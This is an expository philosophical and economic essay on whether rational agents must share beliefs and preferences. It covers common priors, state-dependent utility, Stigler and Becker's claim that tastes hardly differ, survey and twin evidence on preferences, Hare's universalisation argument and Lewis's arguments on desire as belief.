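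According to Hédoin, Harsanyi thought that principles such as simplicity, and treating possibilities as equally likely when nothing favours one of them, could determine which prior was rational. These principles are plausible for lotteries and dice but less helpful for predicting other people, because the right probability for what Owen will do depends on what Owen believes, including what he believes about Ruth. Hédoin argues that Ruth should rely on such principles only if she expects Owen to use them too. He also discusses Herbert Gintis's alternative suggestion that common priors come from a common culture. If so, people in the same community may share a prior, but reason alone does not require them to.

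Game theorists seem to have taken the position that is hardest to defend. It is consistent to think that rationality fixes both priors and tastes, or that it leaves both open. Thinking that it fixes priors but not tastes requires a reason that applies only to priors, and neither the expert test nor Aumann's axioms provides one. Later generalisations have kept the division. Ellis (2018), for example, replaces common priors with the assumption that players have the same preferences "up to tastes" before they learn their private information.

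### Why choices alone do not separate belief from taste

The division also assumes that a theorist can tell which part of a person's behaviour comes from belief and which from taste, but this is hard to do. Suppose Ruth thinks the chance of rain is 0.5, and her utility from £x is x in any weather. Owen thinks the chance is 0.25, but money matters more to him on wet days, when he likes to take taxis. His utility from £x is 2x if it rains and (2/3)x if it is dry.

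| Bet | Ruth's expected utility | Owen's expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| £12 if it rains | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | 0.25 × 24 = 6 |
| £12 if it is dry | 0.5 × 12 = 6 | 0.75 × 8 = 6 |
| £30 if it rains, £6 if it is dry | 15 + 3 = 18 | 15 + 3 = 18 |

They will agree about every bet on the weather, because 0.25 × 2 and 0.75 × 2/3 both equal 0.5. Owen's lower credence in rain exactly cancels the extra value he gives to money when it rains. His utility function is state-dependent, meaning that the value of a prize depends on which state occurs.

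The trick works quite generally. Suppose someone has probabilities p(s) and utility function u, and let f(s) be the outcome of an act f in state s. For any other probabilities q(s) that are above zero in every state,

Σ p(s) × u(f(s)) = Σ q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(f(s)).

So the same person's choices also fit the probabilities q, with the utilities in each state multiplied by p(s)/q(s). Watching the person respond to new evidence doesn't help us tell the two descriptions apart. When evidence rules out some states, the two descriptions may give expected utilities that differ, but only by a factor that is the same for every act, so they still rank the acts alike.

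Savage's axioms exclude some kinds of state-dependence. Under one of them, roughly, someone who prefers one outcome to another must prefer it whatever state occurs. A person who would rather have an umbrella than £5 if it rains, but £5 rather than an umbrella if it is dry, violates this axiom. Under another, the prize must not affect which of two events someone would rather bet on. If Ruth would rather stake £10 on rain than on dry weather, she should make the same choice with £20.

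Neither axiom excludes Owen, though. He ranks every bet the same way Ruth does, so if her preferences satisfy the axioms, his do too. Savage gets a unique set of probabilities only by also requiring that each outcome have the same utility in every state. Savage's theorem then assigns Owen a credence of 0.5 in rain, although Owen thinks the chance is 0.25.

Treating "£12 on a wet day" and "£12 on a dry day" as different outcomes to save the theorem would make Savage's proof depend on impossible acts, such as one that pays "£12 on a wet day" when it is dry. Sugden's outcomes that include regret raise the same problem.

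This affects what it means for two agents to perceive alike but want differently. If state-dependent utilities are allowed, a theorist can describe any group of people who satisfy Savage's axioms as having the same prior, by attributing all their differences to their utilities. The common prior assumption therefore can't be a claim about choices alone. But differences in utility can't always be attributed to beliefs. If, in every state, Ruth prefers tea to coffee and Owen prefers coffee to tea, changing their probabilities can't give them the same utilities, because the weight on a state doesn't affect how they rank the drinks within it. Their tastes therefore differ, as long as "tea" and "coffee" are described fully enough that no further belief is involved.

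Many differences in people's choices could come from either their beliefs or their tastes. If Ruth will pay more than Owen for a bet on rain, she may think rain more likely, or she may have more use for money when it rains. Aumann thought that Savage's axiom about prizes makes sense only if probabilities exist in a person's mind apart from their preferences between acts. If he was right, there is a fact about why Ruth will pay more, but an observer can't discover it from her bets alone.

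Even Owen's choice about the umbrella is ambiguous in this way. He left it at home because he thought the chance of rain was 0.3 and didn't much mind getting wet. A neighbour who saw him leave could just as well suppose that he hates wet clothes as much as Ruth does but thought the chance was only 0.15, since he would have left it at home in that case too. To find out which was true, the neighbour would have to ask Owen how likely he thought rain was and believe his answer.

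## Stigler and Becker's claim that tastes barely differ, from 1977

Game theorists let tastes differ without limit, but George Stigler and Gary Becker, two economists at the University of Chicago, thought their colleagues assumed such differences too freely. They argued that much of what looks like a difference in taste comes from differences in prices, incomes and skills. If they were right, people have nearly the same preferences, whether or not reason requires it.

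### Two readings of a maxim

Stigler and Becker's *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum* (1977) starts from the old saying in its title, that there is no disputing about tastes. People usually take this to mean that an argument should stop once it comes down to a difference in taste. On this reading, we can criticise someone for satisfying their desires inefficiently, but the desires must be taken as given. The law can punish a taste for arson, but nobody can argue an adult out of it. This is close to the standard reply, with an added claim about persuasion.

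Stigler and Becker prefer another reading, in which people do not argue about tastes for the same reason they do not argue about the Rocky Mountains, which stay where they are and "are the same to all men". They hold that tastes neither change capriciously nor differ much from person to person.

Stigler and Becker offer their claim as a policy for research. They argue that economists who explain behaviour by an unusual taste have nothing further to look for and leave the rest to psychologists or anthropologists, whereas those who assume that tastes are the same must keep looking for a difference in prices or incomes. Stigler and Becker think we should choose whichever assumption gives more useful results. They say that nobody can prove theirs directly, because it is a claim about the world and not a proposition in logic, and they admit that it is easy to find things it does not yet explain,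 such as inflation.

Stigler and Becker say only that economists will learn more by supposing that people want the same things. Nothing in the paper implies that a person with unusual tastes would be irrational. Their claim and the thesis that rational agents must share preferences could each be true without the other.

### Music and heroin

In the usual theory of the consumer, people get utility from the goods they buy. Stigler and Becker treat a household as something like a small factory. It combines goods with its own time and skill to produce "commodities", and these are what its members ultimately want:

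U = U(Z₁, …, Zₘ), where Zᵢ = fᵢ(goods, time, skills, other inputs).

Nobody sells these commodities, but each has a "shadow price", the household's cost of producing one more unit. Two households that pay the same prices in shops can therefore face different shadow prices.

The economist Alfred Marshall remarked that the more good music someone hears, the stronger their taste for it is likely to become. Stigler and Becker explain this without assuming that tastes change.

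1. Music appreciation is a commodity, which people produce from listening time and skill.
2. Listening adds to a person's skill, which is a form of what Stigler and Becker call "consumption capital".
3. A skilled listener gets more appreciation out of an hour, so each unit of it costs less time.
4. Because the price has fallen, the listener consumes more appreciation, although the utility function is the same as before.

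Suppose Ruth's time is worth £12 an hour, and as a beginner she gets one unit of appreciation from an hour's listening. A unit costs her £12. When she is four times as skilled, it costs her £3. This leaves out one benefit of listening as a beginner, which is that it makes later listening more productive. The full formula for the shadow price is

π = w/MP − A,

where w is the value of an hour, MP is the extra appreciation that another hour produces, and A is the value of the time she will save later. If A is £5, a unit costs the beginner £7 rather than £12. Near the end of life A approaches zero, since there is little time left to use the skill.

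Whether Ruth also listens for more hours depends on her elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly the amount she wants responds to the price. The table leaves out A and assumes a constant elasticity. With an elasticity of 2, cutting the price to a quarter multiplies the amount she wants by 4² = 16. Since each hour now yields four units, she listens for four times as long.

Stigler and Becker treat heroin the same way, with the signs reversed. People use it to produce euphoria, but using it reduces their capacity to get euphoria from it later. If this capacity falls to a quarter of its earlier level, the price of euphoria quadruples.

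| Change in capital | Elasticity | Amount of the commodity | Amount of the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Musical skill rises fourfold | 2 | 16 times the appreciation | 4 times the hours |
| Musical skill rises fourfold | 0.5 | Twice the appreciation | Half the hours |
| Capacity for euphoria falls to a quarter | 2 | A sixteenth of the euphoria | A quarter of the heroin |
| Capacity for euphoria falls to a quarter | 0.5 | Half the euphoria | Twice the heroin |

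In the last row, the user takes more heroin and gets less out of it, which is roughly how people describe addiction. Stigler and Becker conclude that inelastic demand causes heroin addiction, although people usually suppose that addiction makes demand inelastic. They call an addiction "harmful" only in the sense that consumption lowers later capital. They hold that a user who accurately foresaw the consequences would be worse off if someone prevented them from using heroin, but many users may not have had that foresight.

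On this account, Ruth might go to concerts every week and Owen might never go, even though they have the same utility function for commodities. She may have grown up with a piano in the house. If he had her training and opportunities, he would make the same choices.

### Advertising, fashion and age

Stigler and Becker apply the same method to other behaviour that people attribute to taste. The economist John Kenneth Galbraith had argued that advertising creates desires. Stigler and Becker reply that it leaves desires as they were and changes what people believe they are getting. Suppose a jar of face cream costs £10, and an advertisement convinces Owen that it will do twice as much for his looks as he had thought. He now believes that looking good costs half as much, so he buys more cream. The explanation works even if his belief is false, because they count knowledge "whether real or fancied"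 as an input. The example is like Hume's fruit that looks delicious from a distance, because Owen would stop wanting the cream if he realised his mistake.

Stigler and Becker explain fashion by a desire for social distinction, which they think is as strong in poor countries as in rich ones. But one person usually gains distinction at the expense of others. If Ruth and Owen both want to be the best-dressed person at a party, they have the same taste in Stigler and Becker's sense, but the preference is self-locating, so they still disagree about who that should be.

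Stigler and Becker think young and old people may have the same preferences, even though the young change their habits more when a country develops economically. Older people have spent years acquiring skills suited to the old way of life, and they have fewer years left to benefit from learning new ones. Observers often say instead that the young are more easily seduced by novelty.

### Whether the theory can fit any behaviour

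The obvious objection is that an economist can always invent a commodity or a skill that makes people's tastes come out the same. This is easy to show. Let u_R(x) and u_O(x) be any utility functions whatever for Ruth and Owen, defined over the goods x that they buy. Now say that each of them uses these goods to produce a single commodity, satisfaction, and that their skills differ in such a way that

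Z = u_R(x) in Ruth's household and Z = u_O(x) in Owen's.

Ruth and Owen then both have the utility function U(Z) = Z. If Ruth prefers tea to coffee and Owen prefers coffee to tea, we say that she is better at turning tea into satisfaction. This description leaves their behaviour unchanged but treats all the differences between them as differences in skill rather than taste, much as Kolm treated differences between people as differences in the objects of their preferences.

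The philosopher Alexander Rosenberg (1985), in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics*, describes Becker's theory as a rearrangement of the conventional one, because Becker admits that the conventional theory can be derived from it. The two theories' descriptions of the same change may differ little. In *Virtue Non Est Disputandum?*, the economist Russell Dabbs (2021) imagines a child from a religious home who stops practising as an adult. We can say that this person has lost the taste for religion, or that their "religious capital" has depreciated through neglect, so that an hour in church now produces less than it did.

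Stigler and Becker anticipated the complaint and insisted that they were offering "more than a simple change in language". They argued that tastes provide "endless degrees of freedom", whereas prices and incomes must obey economic laws, such as the law that people buy less of something when its price rises. From this they predicted that a tax on a harmfully addictive good would reduce addicts' consumption relatively little, while a tax on a beneficially addictive good would reduce it a good deal.

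This is a fair defence of particular models. A model can fail if an economist says in advance that education and past listening produce musical skill, and measures both, but not if the economist infers Ruth's skill from how often she goes to concerts. Even a successful model gives only limited support to the claim that tastes are alike. Ruth and Owen might both learn from listening exactly as the model says, while music mattered more to her from the start. To test whether their tastes are the same, someone would have to give them equal skill and equal prices and see whether any difference remained. Stigler and Becker also leave a large gap in their case that tastes hardly differ, since they say they would welcome an explanation of "why some people become addicted to alcohol and others to Mozart".

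Becker later changed his mind, at least in part. According to Dabbs, he conceded that tastes were too important for economists to ignore, and tried to explain how people acquire them. He distinguished "personal capital", which includes the past consumption and experiences that affect a person's utility, from "social capital", which reflects the influence of other people. This theory is more plausible but further from the claim that everyone has the same tastes, since people with different experiences may enjoy different things.

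### Evidence that preferences differ

Economists have since collected much evidence on how far people's preferences differ. It bears directly on Stigler and Becker's claim but only indirectly on the shared-preference thesis, which concerns rational agents who perceive the world identically. No survey has sampled such agents. Respondents may differ because some are making mistakes or because they know different things. Even if they had all agreed, the reason might have been that human beings are built alike, which is how Hume explained the agreement of good judges of art.

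The largest survey is the Global Preference Survey, which Falk, Becker and colleagues (2018) describe in *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences*. (This is Anke Becker, not Gary Becker.) In 2012 it reached about 80,000 people in 76 countries with about 90% of the world's population. The researchers measured patience, willingness to take risks, altruism, trust, and willingness to return favours and to punish unfairness. They chose questions that had predicted how people behaved in experiments with real money. To measure patience, for example, interviewers asked respondents five times to choose between a sum today and a larger sum in 12 months, adjusting the later sum according to the previous answer. They also asked how willing respondents were in general to wait for a benefit.

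People's preferences varied a great deal, mostly within countries. Differences between national averages accounted for 13.5% of the variation in patience, 12.3% in altruism and 9.0% in willingness to take risks. Some of the remaining variation must be noise, since people answer carelessly or change their minds. Falk and colleagues calculate that if the measures were very unreliable, the true share explained by country might be about three times as large, but they are confident that it is no more than half. So national culture is unlikely to explain most of the differences between people.

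These results are awkward for Stigler and Becker, who said that their assumption, applied consistently, implied that people have no time preference. They also said they knew of no important behaviour that economists had explained by assuming time preference. In almost every country surveyed, more patient people were more likely to save and had more education, and people more willing to take risks were more likely to be self-employed and to smoke.

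But people may choose money today for reasons other than caring less about the future. The researchers asked respondents to assume no inflation and adjusted the sums to typical household income in each country, but they could not adjust for each person's debts. Someone with rent due on Friday may take the money today even if they care as much about next year as a neighbour with savings. Stigler and Becker would call this a difference in prices and incomes. Such differences probably explain some of the answers, though they less naturally explain why people would give away different amounts of an unexpected €1,000, one of the questions about altruism.

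### What twins reveal about the sources of difference

Twin studies try to find out where such differences come from. Identical twins share all their DNA, while fraternal twins share on average half of the genes that vary between people. If both kinds of twins have equally similar upbringings, any greater resemblance between identical twins should be due to their genes. In the simplest version of the method, the share of variation due to genes is

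2 × (r_identical − r_fraternal),

where r is the correlation between twins. If the correlation in willingness to take risks were 0.5 for identical twins and 0.3 for fraternal twins, genes would account for 40% of the variation. The shared upbringing would account for another 10%, which is the rest of the resemblance between identical twins. The remaining 50% would come from experiences that twins do not share and from errors of measurement.

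In *Genetic Variation in Preferences for Giving and Risk Taking*, Cesarini, Dawes and colleagues (2009) studied Swedish twins and estimated that genes explain about 20% of the variation in preferences for both giving and risk taking. To measure attitudes to risk, they offered twins six choices between a sure payment and an even chance of winning 100 kronor. In a later review of twin studies, *An analysis of heritability in preferences using behavioral models of decision-making*, Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo give the estimates from these choices as 16% for genes, give or take about 15 percentage points, and 75% for whatever twins do not share. Cesarini, Johannesson and colleagues (2010), in *Genetic variation in financial decision-making*, found a similar figure outside the laboratory. After a pension reform required Swedish adults to choose a portfolio from a large menu of funds, genes explained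 about 25% of the variation in portfolio risk.

Later estimates of genetic influence are higher for risk aversion and very unstable for patience. Kettlewell, Tymula and Yoo (2023), in *The Heritability of Economic Preferences*, paid 560 pairs of Australian twins according to their choices, and separated inconsistent answers from lasting attitudes. In their most general models, genes explained between 36% and 48% of the variation in risk aversion, compared with an average of 25% in earlier studies. For patience, they found no genetic influence in their preferred model and attributed a third of the variation to the family environment. When they didn't correct for attitudes to risk, they found a genetic influence instead of a family one. In some of their simpler models, genes had almost no influence on either preference. Because the results depend so much on the choice of model, it seems safer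 to conclude that genes have some influence on attitudes to risk than to rely on any particular percentage.

Newer findings on genes and abilities are also hard to reconcile. In *Genes, Cognitive Skills, and Preferences*, Graeber, Maneein and Schröder (2026) scored people on many genetic variants associated with cognitive ability. People with higher scores were more averse to risk and more inclined to help others, but not consistently more patient. In the Global Preference Survey, by contrast, people who said they were good at maths were more willing to take risks and more patient. The two studies measured different things, since a high self-rating in maths may reflect confidence as well as ability, and they don't yet show clearly whether cleverer people want different things.

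A genetic influence would not refute Stigler and Becker. Dabbs, following Becker, counts a person's native abilities as part of their capital, and genes could affect those abilities rather than tastes. A person who inherits a steady hand and quick reactions has less to fear from a motorbike, and may ride one without liking danger more than other people do. This is a weaker explanation of choices between a sure payment and a coin toss, where quick reactions don't help.

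A genetic influence would not show that a preference is beyond criticism either, because genes also seem to affect mistaken beliefs. Dooley, Kettlewell and Tymula (2025), in *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence*, studied 1,120 twins and estimated that genes explain about 19% of the variation in how much people overestimate their own performance. That is close to the figure for risk-taking and giving among the Swedish twins. Someone who got six questions right but thinks they got nine is wrong, even if their genes contributed to the mistake. A defender of the shared-preference thesis could say the same about an inherited dislike of risk, but would first need to argue that a dislike of risk can be wrong.

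## Whether knowing or believing something can settle what to want, from 1981

Surveys and twin studies can show that people want different things, but not that any of them ought to want something else. To show that, a defender of the shared-preference thesis needs an argument from what people know or believe to what they want. Philosophers have developed two such arguments since 1981. One is that nobody can fully know what another person wants without coming to want something similar. The other is that wanting something is the same as believing that it is good.

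### Hare on knowing what other people want

The moral philosopher R. M. Hare made the argument about knowledge in *Moral Thinking* (1981). Suppose Ruth is about to take the only umbrella, and she imagines being Owen, who will have to go without. Hare thinks she must imagine having Owen's character, beliefs and desires, as well as getting wet. If Owen has a preference of strength 3 against getting wet, she would have the same preference in his position. Hare claims that if she fully knows this, she already has a preference of strength 3 against getting wet if she were in Owen's position.

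*Preference Utilitarianism by Way of Preference Change?* (Rabinowicz, 2009) explains the principle that the philosopher Allan Gibbard named Conditional Reflection. Under this principle, someone who fully knows what they would prefer in a hypothetical case must now have a preference about that case, in the same direction and of the same strength. Hare thinks this follows from the meaning of "I". He holds that when Ruth calls some possible person "I", she is partly expressing concern for what that person wants. So if she really thinks of a mistreated person as herself, she will hate the mistreatment as much as that person does.

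This is plausible for pain, but less so for other preferences. Rabinowicz points out that he would want to hurt people if he were a sadist, but knowing this does not make him want to hurt people in the event that he becomes a sadist. Broome likewise does not endorse the values he would have as a financial adviser. Rabinowicz suggests that the principle may be a requirement of rationality for people with complete confidence in themselves, rather than a truth about the word "I".

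An argument like the money pump can't defend the principle either. People whose beliefs violate a similar principle can end up accepting bets that are certain to lose them money. But that argument works only if they think the hypothetical case might be actual, and there is no chance that Ruth will turn out to be in exactly Owen's position.

### From three preferences to one judgement

Rabinowicz gives the example of a lecturer who would like to cycle to work on a fine day. Two students, John and Mary, are already waiting for him and would like him to drive, because driving is faster. His preference for cycling has strength 4, and theirs against it have strengths 3 and 2. (Hare largely takes it for granted that such strengths can be compared, which was the problem Harsanyi had tried to solve.) Once the lecturer has imagined being each student, his preferences about cycling are

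(+4, −3, −2).

The first number concerns the actual situation, the second a situation in which he is John, and the third a situation in which he is Mary.

Hare holds that a moral judgement is universal, so the lecturer must prescribe the same action in all three situations. Hare also thinks the lecturer can now treat the disagreement as a conflict between his own desires. Someone who found it slightly inconvenient to move their own bicycle and very inconvenient not to park their car would weigh the two and move the bicycle. Weighing the lecturer's three preferences gives 4 − 3 − 2 = −1, so he ought to drive.

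John and Mary would reach the same conclusion if they knew the others' preferences as fully as the lecturer does, because each would be adding the same three numbers in a different order. Hare also thinks that making a moral judgement is a way of having a preference. So three people who began by wanting different things end up with the same preference about what the lecturer does, much as Harsanyi's observers were supposed to.

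G. F. Schueler and Ingmar Persson found a gap in this argument. The lecturer's three preferences are about three different situations, so they don't conflict. If he cycles, he gets what he wants for the actual situation, and he doesn't frustrate his preference about being John, because he is not John. Similarly, if Ruth is playing White in a chess game against Owen, she may know that she would want Black to win if she were in his position, and may even hope that Black would win in that case. She can still want White to win the game she is actually playing.

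Conditional Reflection therefore gives Ruth a preference about herself in Owen's position, but not yet a preference about Owen. Hare needs the requirement of universality to get from the first to the second. He suggests that she apply one of her preferences to every situation and see whether it outweighs the preference she already has about each. This works for two people, because the stronger preference outweighs the weaker. But the lecturer's +4 is compared with the −3 in one situation and the −2 in another, and it outweighs each separately. He would therefore cycle, even though the students' preferences together outweigh his.

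Persson proposed that the lecturer pretend not to know which of the three people he is. The expected value of cycling is then (4 − 3 − 2)/3 = −1/3, so he drives. Hare did not adopt this solution because he wanted moral reasoning to use all the available information. As Rabinowicz notes, reasoning from a pretence yields only a pretended conclusion.

Rabinowicz and Bertil Strömberg instead suggested that the lecturer look for the uniform set of preferences, (x, x, x), closest to the ones he has. If he measures closeness like ordinary distance in space, by adding the squares of the differences and taking the square root, the best x is the average, which is −1/3 again. If he adds the sizes of the differences instead, the best x is the middle number. For the lecturer this is −2, and he still drives. For (+100, −1, −1), however, the middle number is −1 and the average is nearly 33. Using the middle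 number would therefore let two people's slight objections outweigh the preference of someone with a great deal at stake. The requirement to treat everyone alike doesn't determine which measure to use, and Rabinowicz says he does not know why the one that supports utilitarianism should be correct.

He also asks why the lecturer should change his preferences as little as possible. People have a reason to give up as few beliefs as they can, because they think their beliefs are true. They have no similar reason to keep their preferences, unless preferences are beliefs about what is valuable.

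Daniel Elstein's solution is closest to Hare's own account. The lecturer first turns each preference into a consideration that applies in every situation and that other considerations can outweigh. The considerations now conflict, because he has +4, −3 and −2 in each situation, which add up to −1. But Rabinowicz cannot find a justification for the first step, which needs one most. That step amounts to saying that how the lecturer would feel about cycling if he were John counts against cycling even though he is not John.

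All these solutions also assume that the lecturer is trying to make a moral judgement. If he only wants to know how to get what he wants, he can keep his three preferences. So even if one of the solutions works, Hare has shown only that well-informed people would agree when they judge morally, not that rational people must want the same things.

Zeno Vendler tried to show that there is no gap to fill. He thought that someone who imagines being John is imagining the same situation from John's point of view, and that the "I" that moves between points of view has no character of its own. The three preferences would then be about one situation and would conflict after all. But Rabinowicz replies that people endorse the preferences they would have in other circumstances because they care about themselves, each as a particular person. If the lecturer is really imagining John, his concern for himself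 gives him no reason to adopt John's preferences. This seems to be a serious dilemma for Hare. Either the situations differ and the preferences do not conflict, or the situations are the same and Conditional Reflection does not apply.

### The argument about Jane's hamburger

A similar dispute took place on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality, in the comments on the *Decision Theory FAQ* (2013), which crazy88 co-wrote. The FAQ describes normative decision theory as the study of what a perfectly rational agent with unlimited computing power would choose. In one of its examples, Jane is at a new restaurant and can't decide between a hamburger and monkfish. The philosopher David Pearce objected that a perfectly rational Jane would not eat the hamburger, because the cow's preference not to have its throat cut is stronger than her preference for beef.

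1. A perfectly rational agent represents the world accurately.
2. The world includes facts about what experiences are like for those who have them, such as the cow's terror.
3. Someone who is unmoved by another creature's terror, or enjoys it, has not represented it accurately.
4. Jane's own point of view seems special to her only because it is the one she has direct access to.
5. So a perfectly rational agent gives equal weight to equally strong preferences, whoever has them.

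Pearce compared Jane to someone who raids their own pension fund, ignoring their older self's stronger preference because they can't feel it yet. Most people would call that irrational.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong, replied that Jane has no false beliefs about being special; she correctly predicts what will happen to the cow and then chooses what she wants. He argued that an agent that wants only to make paperclips could know everything about a person's feelings that would help it predict or persuade them, without caring about those feelings. Someone else imagined a "Cow Satan" who has experienced being slaughtered, has studied the subject for centuries, and still gives the cow's preference no weight. Pearce doubted that such a being was possible. Yudkowsky thought that people to whom happiness seems bound to appeal to every mind are mistaking their own motivation for a property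 of happiness.

One participant distinguished two questions that Pearce's third step conflates: whether someone can feel anguish without wanting it to stop, and whether someone can know everything about another's anguish without feeling it. Pearce needs the answer to both to be no. He made his case harder to defend when he said that heroin reportedly produces bliss without desire, since this suggests that feeling can occur without wanting, at least for pleasure.

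Suppose he is right on both points, and Jane can fully understand the cow's terror only by feeling an exact copy of it. She will then want her own terror to stop, but she could stop it by thinking about something else and ordering the hamburger. She will spare the cow only if she cares about terror wherever it occurs, and Pearce's argument doesn't show that knowledge would make her care about that. Schueler and Persson found the same gap in Hare's argument.

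The comparison with the pension fund is better, because Jane's older self is also absent from her present experience. If she ought to care about her older self, we can fairly ask why she need not care about the other. A defender of the standard reply can say that most people want their lives to go well, and that someone who raids their pension defeats that desire. If someone did not care about their old age, the defender would have to agree with Hume that this indifference is not contrary to reason.

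### Two copies of one program

Jane can favour herself without thinking there is something special about her, contrary to what Pearce's fourth step suggests. Skalse (2018), in *Two agents can have the same source code and optimise different utility functions*, describes a case that shows why. Someone writes a program whose goal is to gain resources, and runs two copies of it in the same environment. Each copy tries to get resources for itself, so the two work towards different outcomes. Robert Miles commented that this is possible because the program can use a concept like "me", which refers to a different agent in each copy.

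Let u(w, i) be the resources that copy i has in world w. Both copies have this same function. Suppose there are 10 units to divide, and compare two worlds.

| | Copy 1 gets | Copy 2 gets |
|---|---|---|
| World A | 7 | 3 |
| World B | 3 | 7 |

Copy 1 prefers A and copy 2 prefers B, but both prefer "I get 7" to "I get 3". They share the same self-locating preference but rank the world states in opposite orders.

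The copies may even have the same inputs. If neither can tell whether it is copy 1 or copy 2, and each thinks the two equally likely, both worlds are worth (7 + 3)/2 = 5 to each of them. Both copies are indifferent between the worlds, so they agree about them. But each can still try to take 7 units from a common pile of 10, whichever copy it is, and they can't both succeed. Two agents with the same program, evidence and beliefs can therefore want incompatible things.

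Because the copies are exactly alike, neither can be making a mistake that the other avoids. Anyone who thinks that rational agents must rank world states alike has to say, with Pearce, that both are wrong to favour themselves. Someone who means self-locating preferences can say that the copies agree, but this agreement won't stop them fighting over the pile, and it comes from the programmer rather than from reason.

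### Lewis's argument against desire as belief

A LessWrong commenter suggested a more direct route from belief to preference. If it is a fact that harming cows is bad, an agent who believes what is true will believe this, and plausibly someone who believes it should not harm cows. This argument depends on a connection between believing that something is good or bad and wanting or not wanting it, and no longer on feeling what the cow feels.

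David Lewis tried to show in *Desire as Belief* (1988) that one version of this connection is impossible. In his opening example, your department has to choose between two candidates, Meane and Neiss. Neiss is your old friend, fair-minded and pleasant to work with. Meane is the opposite, but is a slightly better philosopher. You vote for Meane because you believe it would be good to appoint him, although you seem to have no desire to. Anti-Humeans take this to show that a belief can move people without help from desire, or that a belief about what is good is itself a kind of desire. Lewis defends the Humean view that people are moved entirely by desire.

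He states the anti-Humean's claim as an equation:

V(A) = C(A is good).

V(A) is how much a rational agent wants A to be true, on a scale from 0 to 1, and C is the agent's credence. If the equation held, any two rational agents with the same credences, including credences about what is good, would want the same things. Here is a simple form of Lewis's argument against it.

1. By Jeffrey's rule, the only probabilities that affect V(A) are probabilities given A.
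2. Learning that A is true doesn't change those probabilities, so it doesn't change V(A).
3. If the equation holds both before and after the agent learns A, then learning A can't change the agent's credence that A is good either. The two propositions are independent.
4. The equation is supposed to hold for every rational agent, whatever they have learned. But learning something else can destroy the independence.

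Let A be "Meane gets the job". Suppose your credence is 0.5 in A and 0.4 in "A is good", and that the two propositions are independent. Your credences in the four combinations are then as follows.

| | A is good | A is not good |
|---|---|---|
| Meane gets the job | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Meane does not get the job | 0.2 | 0.3 |

So far the equation can hold, with V(A) = 0.4. Now a reliable colleague tells you that Meane will get the job, or that it would be good if he did, or both. This rules out the bottom right-hand combination. The other three had a total probability of 0.7, so your credence that A is good rises to 0.4/0.7, or about 0.57. But your credence that A is good given that Meane gets the job is still 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, because the colleague has ruled out none of the ways he could get it. For the same reason, V(A) is still 0.4. You now want Meane to get the job to degree 0.4, but your credence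 that this would be good is about 0.57.

The particular numbers don't matter. If the two propositions are independent, then after the colleague's remark

C(A is good, given that at least one is true) = C(A is good) / C(at least one is true),

and this is higher than your original credence unless that credence was 0 or you were already certain that at least one of the propositions was true. The equation therefore survives only for people who are certain that A will happen, certain that it is good, or certain that it is not.

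### Ways around the result

The obvious remedy is to change the equation. Huw Price suggested that how strongly someone wants A should match their credence that A is good given that A is true. In the example, this credence is 0.4 both before and after the colleague speaks, so the problem disappears. Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, argues that a rational person wants things in proportion to their expected goodness. He thinks both Humeans and anti-Humeans should accept this, and that neither side needs Lewis's equation.

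Even setting the mathematics aside, Broome's proposal seems better than the original because it takes account of how good or bad things might be. Suppose Meane's appointment has a 0.4 chance of having a value of 10 and a 0.6 chance of having a value of −5. Its expected goodness is (0.4 × 10) − (0.6 × 5) = 1. If a bad appointment would be a disaster, with a value of −50, the expected goodness is −26. The credence that the appointment is good is 0.4 in both cases, but nobody sensible would want it equally in both.

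Other philosophers have looked for assumptions that the anti-Humean could reject. In *David Hume, David Lewis, and Decision Theory*, Byrne and Hájek (1997) prove a stronger version of Lewis's result but describe three ways to escape it. In *Desire Beyond Belief*, Hájek and Pettit (2004) examine Lewis's assumption that "A is good" expresses the same proposition before and after the agent learns something. Words such as "I" and "now" express different things on different occasions, and many philosophers think "rational" is similar, because what is rational depends on the agent's state of mind. If "right" works this way, and perhaps "good" too, then the agent's new credence is about a different proposition and Lewis's comparison fails.

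This may save the anti-Humean position, but it helps defenders of the shared-preference thesis less, because their thesis requires "good" to mean the same for Ruth and Owen. If what "good" means for Ruth depends on her state of mind, she and Owen can each be sure that what they want is good without agreeing about anything.

An anti-Humean could also treat beliefs about value as a special case. The colleague's remark was partly about what would be good. If people only learned ordinary facts, and their credences about what is good were independent of all such facts, Lewis's equation would never fail. The serious drawback is that no ordinary fact could then change anyone's mind about what is good. For example, a report of an E. coli outbreak could not lead someone to think eating strawberry ice cream would be less good than they had supposed.

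Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire Expectation Invariance*, reject the argument's second step, that learning A leaves the desirability of A unchanged. Their rejection fits one ordinary sense of "want", in which people stop wanting a job once they know they have it. They also argue that Humeans can accept desire as belief. For example, someone might think that calling a thing good only reports a desire for it. That person's beliefs about what is good would then match their desires, but only because the desires came first. So the equation would not by itself show that reason determines what people want.

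### Desire by necessity

In a sequel, *Desire as Belief II* (1996), Lewis considered another view, which he called desire by necessity. On this view, there are some things that every rational agent necessarily wants. Let w stand for a possibility specific enough to settle everything that matters, and let V* assign each of these a value that is the same for everyone. Then for every rational agent,

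V(A) = Σ C(w, given A) × V*(w).

This is Jeffrey's rule with one set of values built in. Since decision theory doesn't constrain the values of what Schwarz calls an agent's concerns, it must allow every agent to assign the same values. In the example of Meane, let V* be 1 whenever he gets the job and this is good, and 0 whenever he gets it and this is not good. V(A) is then 0.4 both before and after the colleague speaks, and no contradiction arises.

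So Lewis's result does not refute the shared-preference thesis. If desire by necessity is true, any two rational agents with the same credences have the same preferences. They would also treat risk alike, because they maximise the same expected value. If the common values were Ruth's, for example, everyone who put the chance of rain at 0.3 would carry an umbrella. Owen would be irrational to leave his at home, unless his getting wet counts as a different outcome from Ruth's getting wet because he minds it less.

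Nissan-Rozen (2015) later argued that this view also has a problem. In *A triviality result for the "desire by necessity" thesis*, he identifies it with Broome's view about expected goodness and proves that it is compatible with three other reasonable conditions only in trivial cases. Anyone who holds the view must therefore give up at least one of those conditions. But the view doesn't conflict with decision theory alone, as the construction with V* shows.

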